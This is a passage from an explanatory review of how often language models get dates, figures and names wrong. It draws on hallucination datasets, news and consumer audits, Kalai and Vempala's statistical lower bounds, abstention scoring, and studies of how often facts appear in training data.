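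A larger model didn't help. Focus had an AUROC of 0.784 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 0.779 with the 70-billion-parameter version.

### Conversations from 2023

Writing biographies for researchers is still an artificial task. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, used conversations that members of the public had with 25 models between April and August 2023. They removed duplicates and unsafe content from a million conversations and kept those in English with exactly two questions and two answers. They then grouped these by topic, dropped topics that are hard to grade, such as storytelling and programming, and picked the 400 conversations closest to the centres of the remaining groups.

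In the AuthenHallu dataset, Ren and colleagues counted 251 of the 800 answers (31.4%) as hallucinations, but only 157 (19.6%) conflicted with known facts. Another 85 did not address the question, such as one that explained what amphetamines are when the user had asked how to make them. The remaining nine contradicted themselves.

The models are now outdated. Vicuna-13B, a small open model, produced 46% of the 400 conversations, and most of the others came from models of similar size. GPT-4 produced five. The error rates therefore don't show how often a current assistant would be wrong, though the differences between topics might still be informative.

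"Math & Number Problems" and "Dates, Time & Calendar Info" tied for the highest rate, at 60%, compared with 32% for "Geography & World Affairs" and 28% for "Finance & Investment". At first sight, this strongly suggests that numbers and dates are the weak points in everyday use.

The first problem with that reading is sample size. Ren and colleagues do not give the number of conversations behind each rate, but 400 conversations across 24 topics average about 17 conversations, or 33 answers, per topic. For a topic of that size, chance could move a rate of 60% by about 17 points either way, and by more if the two answers in a conversation tend to fail together. Both topics are probably worse than the 31.4% average, but they may be no worse than "AI Models & Machine Learning", which had a rate of 42%.

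The second problem is that the rates depend on what people asked. The most typical words in the dates topic include "today", "current", "yesterday", "tomorrow" and the days of the week, so many of these users apparently wanted to know what day it was. A model can only guess this unless the surrounding software supplies the date, and a wrong guess doesn't show how well it recalls when a treaty was signed. The typical words in the mathematics topic are "prime", "solve", "equation" and "square root", so that rate mostly concerns calculation. In one example from the dataset, a bat and a ball cost $1.20 together and the ball costs 20 cents more than the bat. The bat costs 50 cents, but the model's algebra contradicted itself along the way.

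Questions about a country's population or the year of a war would probably fall under geography. The topics group conversations by subject, so any type of claim can appear under any topic.

People also found it hard to agree on which answers were faulty. Three annotators labelled the same 200 conversations, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.591, which researchers usually call moderate. Kappa is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. If each annotator marked about 31% of the answers as faulty, two of them would disagree on roughly one answer in six. A lead annotator settled the disagreements. Only one person labelled the other 200 conversations, which make up half of the dataset.

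Automatic checking did not solve this problem. Ren and colleagues asked six newer models to spot the faulty answers. Google's Gemma-3-27B caught the most, 72%, but nearly half of the answers it flagged were not faulty.

### Audits of public assistants

Unlike the 2023 models, most of the products people use today can search the web. Broadcasters, fact-checkers and consumer groups have tested these products on questions about news, public services and money. These audits come closest to real use, but they mostly do not separate errors in dates, figures and names.

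In the best-known study, conducted by the BBC in 2025, more than half of the answers about news had significant errors, and about a fifth introduced wrong dates, numbers or people, as Stokel-Walker reports in *7 ways we're trusting AI too much* (2026). The figure of a fifth combines all three types of claim, so it can't be used to compare how often each type was wrong.

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, then ran a larger study. In June and July 2025, staff from 22 broadcasters evaluated more than 3,000 answers to questions about the news. The accompanying BBC/EBU toolkit describes what makes a good answer and which problems need fixing, including an over-confident tone.

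In a newer audit, the company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections had at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). This is again a pooled figure, and it counts answers instead of claims. Answers with more claims have more chances to contain an error, so even a model that is right on 98% of claims would make at least one error in about a third of its 20-claim answers.

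#### Facts that used to be true

Some of the BBC's examples show why errors can't be sorted by type from the wrong words alone. ChatGPT stated that Rishi Sunak was still the UK's prime minister and Nicola Sturgeon still Scotland's first minister, as the technology news site DIGIT reported. The wrong part of each answer is a person's name, but both people had held those offices, so the model's error was about time. These answers would count as entity errors if classified by their form, but as temporal errors if classified by what went wrong.

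The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its October 2026 report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, found that many answers were accurate, but that chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Suppose a weekly benefit rises from £90 to £94 in April and a chatbot gives £90 in May. That figure was correct in March, and a grader with a 5% tolerance would accept it, but someone relying on the answer would have the wrong amount.

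Question sets with fixed answers have to avoid facts that change, because the reference answers would go out of date. Audits can include such facts, and this is probably the most useful thing audits add to the comparison of claim types. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* (2026), a Turkish news story, Full Fact asked Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok 22 questions every day for ten weeks and graded the answers manually. Repeating the questions is a good way to find out whether a chatbot changes its answer, but 22 questions are a small sample of dates and figures, so the size of the problem is harder to judge.

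Models can be wrong about where a claim applies, much as they can about when it applies. Asked about rules that differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, several models gave the rule for one part of the UK as if it applied throughout.

#### Wrong dates attached to wrong pictures

In an earlier Full Fact trial, published in August 2026, reporters asked models about claims they were about to fact-check and recorded 39 major errors in five months. Judging by the published descriptions, 21 errors were about whether an image or video was genuine, 11 were about the place, time or event it showed, and seven were false statements of other kinds. None of the 39 was mainly about a quantity.

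This reflects what circulates online more than what models find difficult. The reporters chose claims they already suspected were false or misleading, many of which came with pictures. Full Fact also does not give the total number of questions, so readers cannot calculate an error rate from the 39 errors.

Four models mistook footage of a September 2025 march for one by the same movement in May 2026, a purely temporal error. When asked about a video of a fire in Glasgow, ChatGPT said that an Israeli outlet had first posted it on October 26, 2024, and that it showed a building on a named street in Tel Aviv. The outlet, date, city and street were all wrong, probably because the model had matched the video to the wrong event. A tally by claim type would still count four errors, one temporal and three about entities, rather than one mistake.

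Search helped in some of these cases and hurt in others. After Full Fact published its articles, every model that had treated a fake picture of a Ryanair window as real changed its answer. Grok also withdrew a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, then added that he was not the mayor of New York. One Gemini model wrote that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and linked to fake news articles as evidence. It may have accurately copied the claim from one of them.

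OpenAI pointed out that Full Fact had used its developer interface, which differs from the ChatGPT that consumers see, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and reported that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims in a retest. These are reasonable objections to treating the 39 errors as a measure of the consumer products. But Google ran its retest after Full Fact had contacted the company, and by then some of the fact-checks were online for the model to find.

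#### Money questions

Financial advice should be a good place to look for numeric errors because many answers include a rate, a limit or a deadline. The British consumer organisation Which? put 15 common personal finance questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity, and to the AI summaries in Google's search results. It chose the questions from search trends, on subjects such as pensions, tax and mortgages. The tools were generally good at finding and summarising information from the web, and did better on simpler questions.

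The scores are a poor measure of errors in figures in particular. Researchers gave each answer up to 20 points each for accuracy, honesty, usefulness, clarity and ethical responsibility. An answer with a badly wrong figure could lose every accuracy point and still score up to 80 out of 100.

According to a Which? press release, Meta's assistant got both the timings and the amount wrong when asked about compensation for a delayed flight. Compensation depends partly on the length of the delay, so the two errors may have a single cause, such as reading the wrong line of a table. The release also describes mistakes that involved no figures. Copilot told users that they are always entitled to a full refund when a flight is cancelled or delayed, and ChatGPT said travel insurance was mandatory for visits to the Schengen area, when only people travelling on a visa are legally required to have it.

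Most of these audits contain far too few claims to give separate error rates for dates, figures and names. An audit needs about 250 independent claims of each type to distinguish an error rate of 15% from one of 25% with reasonable reliability. A set of 15 or 22 questions can't provide that many. The European broadcasters' 3,000 answers and Forum AI's 3,100 questions probably could, if annotators labelled each claim by type and recorded correct claims as well as wrong ones.

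## Statistical theory: facts that follow a rule and facts that do not

In the question sets, a subject's obscurity seemed to matter more than whether the answer was a date, a name or a number. Statistical theory offers a reason. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved that a model trained to imitate text will generate some false statements even if every sentence in its training data is true. The share of false statements depends on how often the training data repeat facts of that kind.

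### Arbitrary and systematic facts

The proof covers only arbitrary facts, which no rule predicts. In Kalai and Vempala's example, Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. If that fact is missing from the training data, a model cannot work out what Wilkins ate. A systematic fact follows from a rule that a model can learn from other examples. For instance, a model that has learned to compare numbers can get one of their examples, 572 < 120523, right even if nobody has written it down.

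Claims of the same type can state either arbitrary or systematic facts. Among temporal claims, Helga Morrow's date of birth, 9 March 1951, is an arbitrary fact, but the fact that this date was a Friday is systematic because the calendar follows rules.

### Estimating what the training data left out

For arbitrary facts, we need to know how much the training data left out. We can't count the missing facts directly, but a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953 gives a good estimate.

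Suppose that a training text contains 20 sentences stating someone's birthday. Eight give Albert Einstein's, five Marie Curie's and three Frida Kahlo's. The other four come from obituaries, each for a different private individual. If one sentence is removed at random, the other 19 still contain the same birthday unless the sentence came from an obituary. The chance that the removed birthday appears in none of the others is therefore 4 in 20, or 20%. A 21st sentence from the same source is in almost the same position, so the chance that it gives an unseen birthday is also about 20%.

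In symbols, let *p* be the share of the source that states a particular fact, and *n* the number of sentences sampled. Adding up over all facts gives

$$\text{expected share seen once} = \sum p(1-p)^{n-1}, \qquad \text{expected share unseen} = \sum p(1-p)^{n}$$

These differ by at most 1/*n*. The estimate from a single sample also varies by chance, which makes it useless when the sample has only 20 sentences. With a million sentences, the estimate is within about half a percentage point of the truth 95% of the time, according to the guarantee that Kalai and colleagues use.

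Kalai and Vempala call the share of statements whose fact appears only once the monofact rate. In the toy text, four of the seven people (57%) appear once, but the monofact rate is 20% because the denominator is the number of statements, not people. The estimate therefore applies to a mix of questions in which Einstein comes up eight times as often as anyone from the obituaries. A test with one question for each person in the world would be much harder.

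### The lower bound on false statements

A model that imitates its source well will state new facts, meaning ones absent from its training data, about as often as the source does. If a fifth of the birthdays in the source are missing from the training data, about a fifth of the birthdays the model generates will also be new. But the model has no evidence about which new birthdays are true, so nearly all of them will be false.

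This argument needs the model to be calibrated, so that its probabilities match how often things really occur. A calibrated weather forecaster sees rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Kalai and Vempala apply the same idea to the facts a model generates, and prove that with at least 99% probability

$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \text{monofact rate} - \text{miscalibration} - 300 \times \frac{\text{true statements}}{\text{possible false statements}} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

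The hallucination rate is the share of the model's statements that are false. Miscalibration runs from 0 to 1 and is subtracted because a model can avoid errors by imitating its source badly. For example, a model that only repeated Einstein's birthday would never be wrong. But that birthday makes up only about 40% of the source, so the model's miscalibration would be about 0.6 and the bound would fall below zero.

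The ratio of true to false statements is tiny for lunches, because Wilkins might have eaten many things in many places. It is large enough to matter for birthdays without a year. Each true birthday has 364 false alternatives, so the term is 300/364, or 0.82, and a monofact rate of 20% guarantees nothing. Adding a birth year from a known century raises the number of false dates to about 36,500, which reduces the term to less than one percentage point. The last term allows for sampling error and is 0.7 percentage points for a million statements.

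The proof also assumes that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Kalai and Vempala call this assumption regularity and relax it somewhat in other versions of the theorem. Another version gives each type of fact its own lower bound, based on that type's monofact rate and miscalibration, so a single model can have a high bound for one type and none for another.

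### Judging a statement and generating one

The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues extends the result to models that respond to questions and can answer "I don't know". It does this by comparing generation with an apparently easier task, which is judging whether a given statement is valid. In the judging test, half the statements are true ones from the source and half are random false ones. Any language model can serve as the judge. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1 divided by the number of possible false statements. The theorem is then

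$$\text{generation error rate} \ge 2 \times \text{judging error rate} - \frac{\text{valid answers}}{\text{false answers}} - \text{miscalibration}$$

The factor of two arises because false statements make up half of the judging test. If there are N false statements, each has a weight of 1/(2N) in the test. When the judge wrongly accepts one, the model must generate it with at least twice that probability. When the judge rejects a true statement, the model has given it too little probability. A calibrated model must then spread the missing probability over other unlikely statements, almost all of which are false.

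If the monofact rate for birthdays is 20%, about 20% of the questions will concern people whose birthdays are not in the training data. Even if the judge is perfect on the other 80%, it can only guess on these questions and will be wrong half the time, so it misjudges 10% of all statements. Doubling that gives a generation error rate of at least 20%.

The corrections make this less exact. Each birthday question has two valid answers (the true date and "I don't know") and 364 false ones, which takes off about half a point. A sampling term takes off another 1.5 points with 100 million training examples, or 12 points with a million. The guaranteed minimum is therefore about 18% with the larger training set and 8% with the smaller, before subtracting any miscalibration.

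Under the theorem, the birthdays a model gets wrong can differ from those that appeared once in its training data. A model with perfect memory would answer those correctly and make its errors on people it had never encountered. Kalai and colleagues construct such a model, which memorises everything in its training data and guesses evenly among the options for the rest. Its expected error rate is just under 20%, so no general proof could put the minimum error rate much higher. Real models would do worse because they also forget some facts they saw once.

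### What follows for dates, places and quantities

| Claim | How often the fact is likely to appear | Statistical floor on errors |
|---|---|---|
| Full birth date of an obscure person | Perhaps once, in an obituary | High |
| Capital of a country | Very often | None |
| Sum or comparison of two numbers | Doesn't matter, because a rule gives the answer | None |
| Title and author of a published article | Several times, on web pages and in indexes | Low |
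| Population of a small town | Rarely, but partly predictable | Depends on the tolerance |

The entries for birth dates, capitals and articles follow *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the 2025 paper. They are expectations about how often these facts repeat, and researchers have to check them by counting facts in real training text.

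The theory gives no reason for dates to be inherently harder than places. If an obituary contains the only mention of someone's birthday and birthplace, the two facts have the same monofact rate. A model may be able to guess the birthplace from the person's name and nationality, which breaks the regularity assumption, but this helps little unless the question is coarse. Suppose 20% of the facts are unseen. If the model guesses the right town one time in ten, its error rate falls only from 20% to 18%. If the question asks only for the country and the model guesses correctly seven times in ten, the rate falls to 6%. The 21-point gap between dates and places for GPT-4o in *FactNet* therefore probably arises because either the place questions are coarse or the places appear more often in the training data.

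Durations often combine both kinds of fact. The subtraction that gives someone's age on taking office is systematic, but the two dates are usually arbitrary. If each date has an independent 20% chance of being missing from the training data, at least one is missing in 36% of cases, and the model cannot calculate the age from them even with perfect arithmetic. If both dates come from the same obituary, they are either both present or both missing, and the figure stays at 20%.

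#### No floor does not mean no errors

A statistical floor of zero for arithmetic means only that the training data need not cause errors; the model may still be badly suited to the task. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3 each time. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. Kalai and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the model, because models process text as tokens rather than individual letters, and written reasoning gets around this.

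A trigram model, an older kind of language model, predicts each word from the previous two. After both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", it can use only the words "out of", so it can't reliably choose "her mind" for the first and "his mind" for the second. Kalai and colleagues prove that its error rate over the two is at least 50%, however much text it is trained on.

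References to articles and books show that a low monofact rate does not guarantee reliability. Authors and publishers advertise their work, so most titles should appear several times in the training data, and the minimum error rate should be low. Yet models have been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the models lacked the capacity to store so many titles along with everything else. This is consistent with the theory, which sets only a lower bound on errors.

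#### Populations and other partly predictable figures

Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that their regularity assumption may fail for facts with "a mild systematic component". Many quantities seem to fit that description, including town populations, which they do not discuss. The exact population of a small town is arbitrary, but the town's rough size can be predicted from how many schools it has or whether it has a hospital.

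Suppose a model can tell from such clues that a town has between 2,000 and 8,000 people. A guess has almost no chance of being exactly right. If answers within 5% count as correct, about 14 separate answers cover the whole range, so a guess succeeds roughly one time in 14. The error rate on unseen towns then falls only from nearly 100% to about 93%. If the question were only whether the town has more than 1,000 people, the model would make no errors.

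An older figure can help a model estimate a newer one. If a town grew from 5,000 to 5,150 between two censuses, a model that knows only the first number can give it as the answer and be within 3% of the second. That answer would fail under exact matching but pass with a 5% tolerance. Knowing one person's birthday doesn't help a model estimate another person's.

The tolerance also weakens the theorem. With 14 possible answers instead of 365, the correction for valid and false answers rises from half a percentage point to about 15 points, which would remove most of a 20% floor. The theory therefore does not apply to all quantities in the same way. An exact census count for an obscure region behaves much like a birthday, while a rough population behaves more like something a model can work out.

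### An experiment with controlled repetition

Researchers can't easily change how often facts appear on the internet, so Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, made their own training data. They drew facts from Pareto distributions, in which a few items appear very often and many appear rarely. They set the monofact rate by changing the shape of the distribution.

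The simplest models were bigram models, which predict each item from the one before. Each fact was a list of six items from the film database IMDb: an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. Each model learned from 10,000 of these lists and generated 10,000 new ones. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

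The 50% is lower than the monofact rate, which the theorem allows because miscalibration rose too. The monofact rate alone is therefore a poor estimate of the number of errors. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied with the model and the data, and they treat the bound as a qualitative guide.

They then trained four small transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, on invented biographies. Each biography gave a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job title and employer. The monofact rate ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and the models again learned faster and hallucinated less when fewer biographies appeared only once.

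This is good evidence that repetition matters, since the researchers varied it directly. It doesn't show whether dates are harder than places when both are repeated equally often. The researchers repeated whole biographies, so a person's birth date appeared as often as their hometown, but the main results combine all the attributes. Separate error rates for birth dates and hometowns would have been a useful test of whether the type of claim matters.

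#### Making the model worse calibrated on purpose

The bound allows a model to hallucinate less by becoming less calibrated, and Miao and Kearns tested this as well. In one run, where 27.65% of the facts were monofacts, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times late in training. The hallucination rate of T5-Small, one of the transformers, fell by about 40%. Its error rate on direct questions stayed roughly where it had been before the repetition, but would have kept falling slowly without it.

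The theory does not explain the effect of timing. Late repetition helped both T5 models but increased hallucination in both GPT-2 models, which improved by 8–10% when the repetition came early instead.

The improvement could also have a less impressive explanation. A model that has seen some biographies ten extra times may recite them more often, leaving fewer opportunities to make something up. This bias, which Miao and Kearns warn about, would reduce errors when the model chooses what to write about, but would not help a user who asks for the birthday of someone whose biography was not repeated.

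### Whether calibration is really to blame

Das and Srivastava (2026) argue in *Innovation* that giving up calibration is not enough to prevent hallucination, even if good imitation causes it. They define innovation as the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, a calibrated model with many unseen facts must innovate, and any model that innovates will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated.

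Das and Srivastava also identify a weakness in one of the earlier bounds. If the proof assumes only that unseen statements are equally likely to be true, the correction grows with the size of the training data. For birthdays, that version guarantees nothing once the data contain more than about 364 statements. Kalai and Vempala avoid the problem by also assuming that unseen statements have the same expected frequency. Das and Srivastava do not need this second assumption, and their bounds on a model that innovates do not weaken as the training data grow.

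Half of their result is true almost by definition, because the training data in this framework contain only true statements, so any false statement must be new. The other half depends on the model having no way to tell which new statements are true. That assumption is reasonable for birthdays but wrong for 572 < 120523, which can be both new and correct. The objection therefore changes the explanation for errors on arbitrary facts, but not the difference between arbitrary and systematic facts.

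### Declining to answer

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have been through just the first stage of training. They disagree with researchers who have concluded from results of this kind that it is inevitable in general. Their counterexample is a program that answers questions using a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it imitates ordinary text very poorly.

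Later training can move a model in this direction. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated as a base model and less so after reinforcement learning, in which developers reward preferred answers. This result supports the argument only indirectly, because the theorems use calibration over whole facts.

Retrieval can also reduce errors. Kalai and Vempala point out that even a database built entirely from the training data could help, because a model may fail to recall something it has seen. But if the search finds nothing useful, the model still has to choose between guessing and declining to answer.

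Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, and the results show how much the choice between answering and declining can matter. The older o4-mini declined 1% of the questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The older model's accuracy was two points higher, although it made almost three times as many errors.

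#### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that this kind of scoring helps hallucination persist, because developers choose models and training methods partly by their test scores. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, scores answers from 1 to 10, and under its instructions "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer that contains factual errors.

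This shows that the incentive exists, but not how many errors it causes. GPT-5-thinking-mini is evidence that a developer will sometimes accept slightly lower accuracy to get far fewer errors.

In the 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues tested the incentive on four models, using the full SimpleQA set. They had each model answer twice and then judge whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the first answer stood, and otherwise the model abstained. The paper gives scores with no penalty and with a penalty of one point per mistake, and subtracting one from the other gives the share of wrong answers:

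| Model | Correct, one answer | Wrong, one answer | Correct, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the errors but also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

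When each question stated the scoring rule, as Kalai and colleagues propose, the check improved all four models' scores at every penalty, including zero. The improvement at zero is less striking because the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers there instead of abstaining. Once the penalty for a mistake reached one point, the check improved every score even when the questions did not mention the penalty. This suggests that penalising errors is enough to make the check worth adopting. Stating the rule is useful for testing whether a model can adjust to it.

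The four models abstained more often as the stated penalty for a mistake rose, but not often enough. When the penalty was three or nine points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

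## Training data: how often facts, dates and digits appear

Statistical theory predicts more errors on facts that the training text rarely repeats. Measuring how often real training text repeats a fact is hard because the text runs to trillions of tokens, most developers keep theirs secret, and the same fact can be worded in many ways. A search for "Helga Morrow was born in Trieste" would miss "Morrow, a native of Trieste" and sentences that call her "she".

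### Counting the documents behind an answer

Because a fact can be worded in many ways, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted pairs of names in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. Software called an entity linker matched names in 2.1 terabytes of text to database entries, which took about three weeks. A pair of names is only a rough sign that a document states the fact. When the researchers checked 300 documents counted this way, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

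Accuracy on trivia questions closely followed the number of training documents that mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, an open model from 2022, answered about 25% of questions correctly when ten documents mentioned both names, and more than 55% when 10,000 did. Counting only the documents that mention Dante, or only those that mention Florence, predicted accuracy less well. Among pairs that appeared together fewer than five times, these single-name counts had no correlation with accuracy.

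Mallen and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, measured each subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page views, which are easier to obtain. They tested models on PopQA, a set of questions they made from Wikidata facts. The models answered reliably from memory only when the subject was popular, and needed retrieval for other subjects.

In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled the people, places and organisations mentioned in English Wikipedia, including indirect mentions such as "the team" and "his hometown", then trained 12 small models on it. The number of passages mentioning both subject and answer predicted the models' accuracy on PopQA better than page views did. This makes sense because millions of people can visit an actor's page that mentions the actor's religion only once.

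#### Rare facts differ in other ways

These correlations don't prove that repetition improves accuracy. Obscure people often have unusual names, which may split into awkward tokens, and questions about them may be harder. Kandpal and colleagues tested whether repetition was the cause in two ways.

People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest supporting documents, where the models were least accurate. This suggests that the questions about rare facts were not badly written. But these people had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, so their scores don't show whether rare facts are harder to remember.

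In the second, much better check, the researchers trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on a large web collection called C4, then trained another after deleting every document relevant to a sample of trivia questions, which removed about 30% of the text. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many supporting documents. Unusual names can't explain the difference, because the questions and names were the same for both models.

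The two models did about equally badly on questions that had few documents to begin with. The experiment therefore shows that losing thousands of documents hurts performance, but not how much a model gains when a fact appears ten times instead of once. Miao and Kearns's invented biographies provide some of that evidence, but only for small models.

#### Dates mostly fall outside the counts

A bigger problem for comparing claim types is that entity linkers look for named things. Kandpal and colleagues discarded any question if the software found no entity in its answer, which probably removed most questions answered by a bare date or figure. Gottesman and colleagues also count pairs of entities, so their results cover relations such as country, religion and screenwriter.

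The best evidence on frequency concerns entity facts. Counting quantities the same way would be harder, because an "11" near Morrow's name could be her years in office, a count of ships or a page number.

### Whether the link survives in larger models

Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need around a quadrillion parameters to do well on questions about rarely mentioned facts. Models have since improved a great deal while staying far smaller than that, so the estimate is a poor guide to current models. However, their accuracy still depends on how often a fact appears in the training data.

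Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million papers, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. Software checked the title, authors, year, venue and identifier of each reference, and a model judged its relevance. For 16 models of known size, the researchers fitted this formula to the resulting score, which runs from 0 to 1:

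$$\text{score} = \sigma(1.48\log_{10}P + 0.46\log_{10}S - 5.19)$$

Here *P* is the number of parameters in billions, *S* is the number of papers on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The coefficients imply that making a model ten times larger helps as much as multiplying the number of papers by about 1,600. Together, size and topic frequency explain 60% of the variation in scores. Models of the same size had scores that differed by up to 0.23, so training matters too.

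DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model tested, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rarer topic, roughly 30 times as many as DeepSeek has, although their printed coefficients give about 33 trillion. These two topics overstate the link between topic frequency and DeepSeek's scores, which had a correlation of only 0.02 across all 24 topics. The median correlation for the 38 models was 0.55.

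The rare topics were also harder because there were fewer papers to choose from. A model asked about climate change can list ten famous papers out of a million, but on rural school dropout it has to name almost a third of everything published. The score therefore depends partly on how many lesser-known papers the model has to name.

Comparing within topics avoids some of this difficulty. Among the real papers each model recalled, the median citation count was 2,419 for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. The larger model tended to recall less famous papers, as the frequency explanation predicts.

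Results from Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models, also suggest that a model can retain a name without the date that goes with it. Eight of its nine political science references were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years. But the instructions asked for ten distinct references, and changing the year may have been the model's only way to produce a reference that looked new.

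#### Stored but not recalled

A model can lack a rare fact, or it can have the fact stored but fail to recall it when asked an ordinary question. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) separates these cases using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The researchers counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original article up to where the fact appears. They then asked about the fact without the article, in both directions, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

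These are the results for Gemini 3 Pro without written reasoning:

| | Most-visited fifth of pages | Least-visited fifth | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5.0 points |
| Stored facts recalled | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21.3 points |

Calderon and colleagues conclude that the main problem for frontier models is now recall, especially of rare facts. They are probably right, but their scoring exaggerates the gap between storage and recall. They counted a fact as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but as recalled only if it passed all four.

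If the tests were independent, and the model passed each one 95% of the time for popular facts and 89% for rare ones, it would appear to store 99.8% of the popular facts and 98.8% of the rare ones, a gap of one point. But it would recall only 81% and 63%, a gap of about 19 points. Tests of the same fact are not independent, so the true distortion is smaller, but the rules must still cause some of the difference between the two rows.

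The effect of written reasoning is better evidence for their view. When models designed to reason could not recall a fact directly, reasoning recovered it 40–65% of the time if the fact was stored, but only 5–20% of the time if it was not. In Gemini 3 Pro, reasoning cut the recall gap between popular and rare facts from about 21 points to 12.5. So frequency still matters for recall in a very large model, even one that has stored nearly everything on the test.

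### Places and names during the training of OLMo-7B

A model should learn a kind of fact sooner if it appears more often in the training data. *Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi et al., 2025) tested 40 snapshots from the training of OLMo-7B, an open model, on 160 facts. In one group of facts, the answer was usually a place, such as a country's capital or a company's headquarters. In the other, it was a person's name, such as the director of a film or the head of a company.

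The place group first reached 80% accuracy at the fifth snapshot, after about 105 billion tokens. The name group reached it at the fourteenth, after about 290 billion. Both points came early in the full training run of 2.7 trillion tokens.

The model learned the two groups of facts at different speeds, but this doesn't show that the finished model is better at places. The researchers kept only facts that the finished model answered correctly with at least 75% confidence, so both groups had to end up with high accuracy.

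Hakimi and colleagues suggest that names took longer because the training text contains more prominent people than prominent places, so there are more candidates to choose from. A simpler explanation is that the subjects and answers in the name group appeared less often. By the researchers' own counts, they appeared about 2,000 times each on average, compared with about 92,000 for those in the place group.

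Frequency doesn't fully explain how quickly the relations were learned. Film directors were the slowest to learn, although the films and directors appeared more often (643 times on average) than the books and authors (529 times). The number of possible answers probably matters too. The "place" group also included official languages and sports, and its 12 athletes seem to have played only four sports, so a model can often guess such answers correctly.

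Gottesman and colleagues also found differences between relations in their 1-billion-parameter model. Its learning of facts about countries peaked between training steps 80,000 and 100,000, and its learning of facts about religion peaked earlier, between steps 60,000 and 80,000. Frequency did not fully determine which facts the model learned or retained. It forgot some facts that had appeared more than 1,000 times in a training interval and learned some that had appeared ten times or fewer.

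Neither study followed dates or quantities in the same way, so this evidence does not explain the large gap between dates and places in *FactNet*.

### Sums and the digit 1

Frequency could affect calculation too, which is more surprising because a learned rule should work equally well on common and rare numbers. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) found that models were more accurate on arithmetic problems whose numbers appeared more often in the training text. Earlier researchers had searched the training data for whole sums, found few, and concluded that GPT-3 was probably not just reproducing memorized answers. Razeghi and colleagues objected that the frequency of single numbers could affect performance even if the exact sum never appeared.

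Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, looked for a similar effect in single digits. Benford's law describes the first digits of numbers in many real collections, such as populations and financial records. The share of numbers that start with digit *d* is

$$P(d) = \log_{10}\left(1+\frac{1}{d}\right)$$

Under Benford's law, about 30% of numbers begin with 1 and less than 5% begin with 9. Shao and colleagues found that numbers in Olmo-Mix-1124, a 22.4-terabyte collection of training text, closely follow this law. A model trained on such text is exposed to many more numbers that begin with 1 than with 9, and might therefore favour 1 when its prediction is uncertain.

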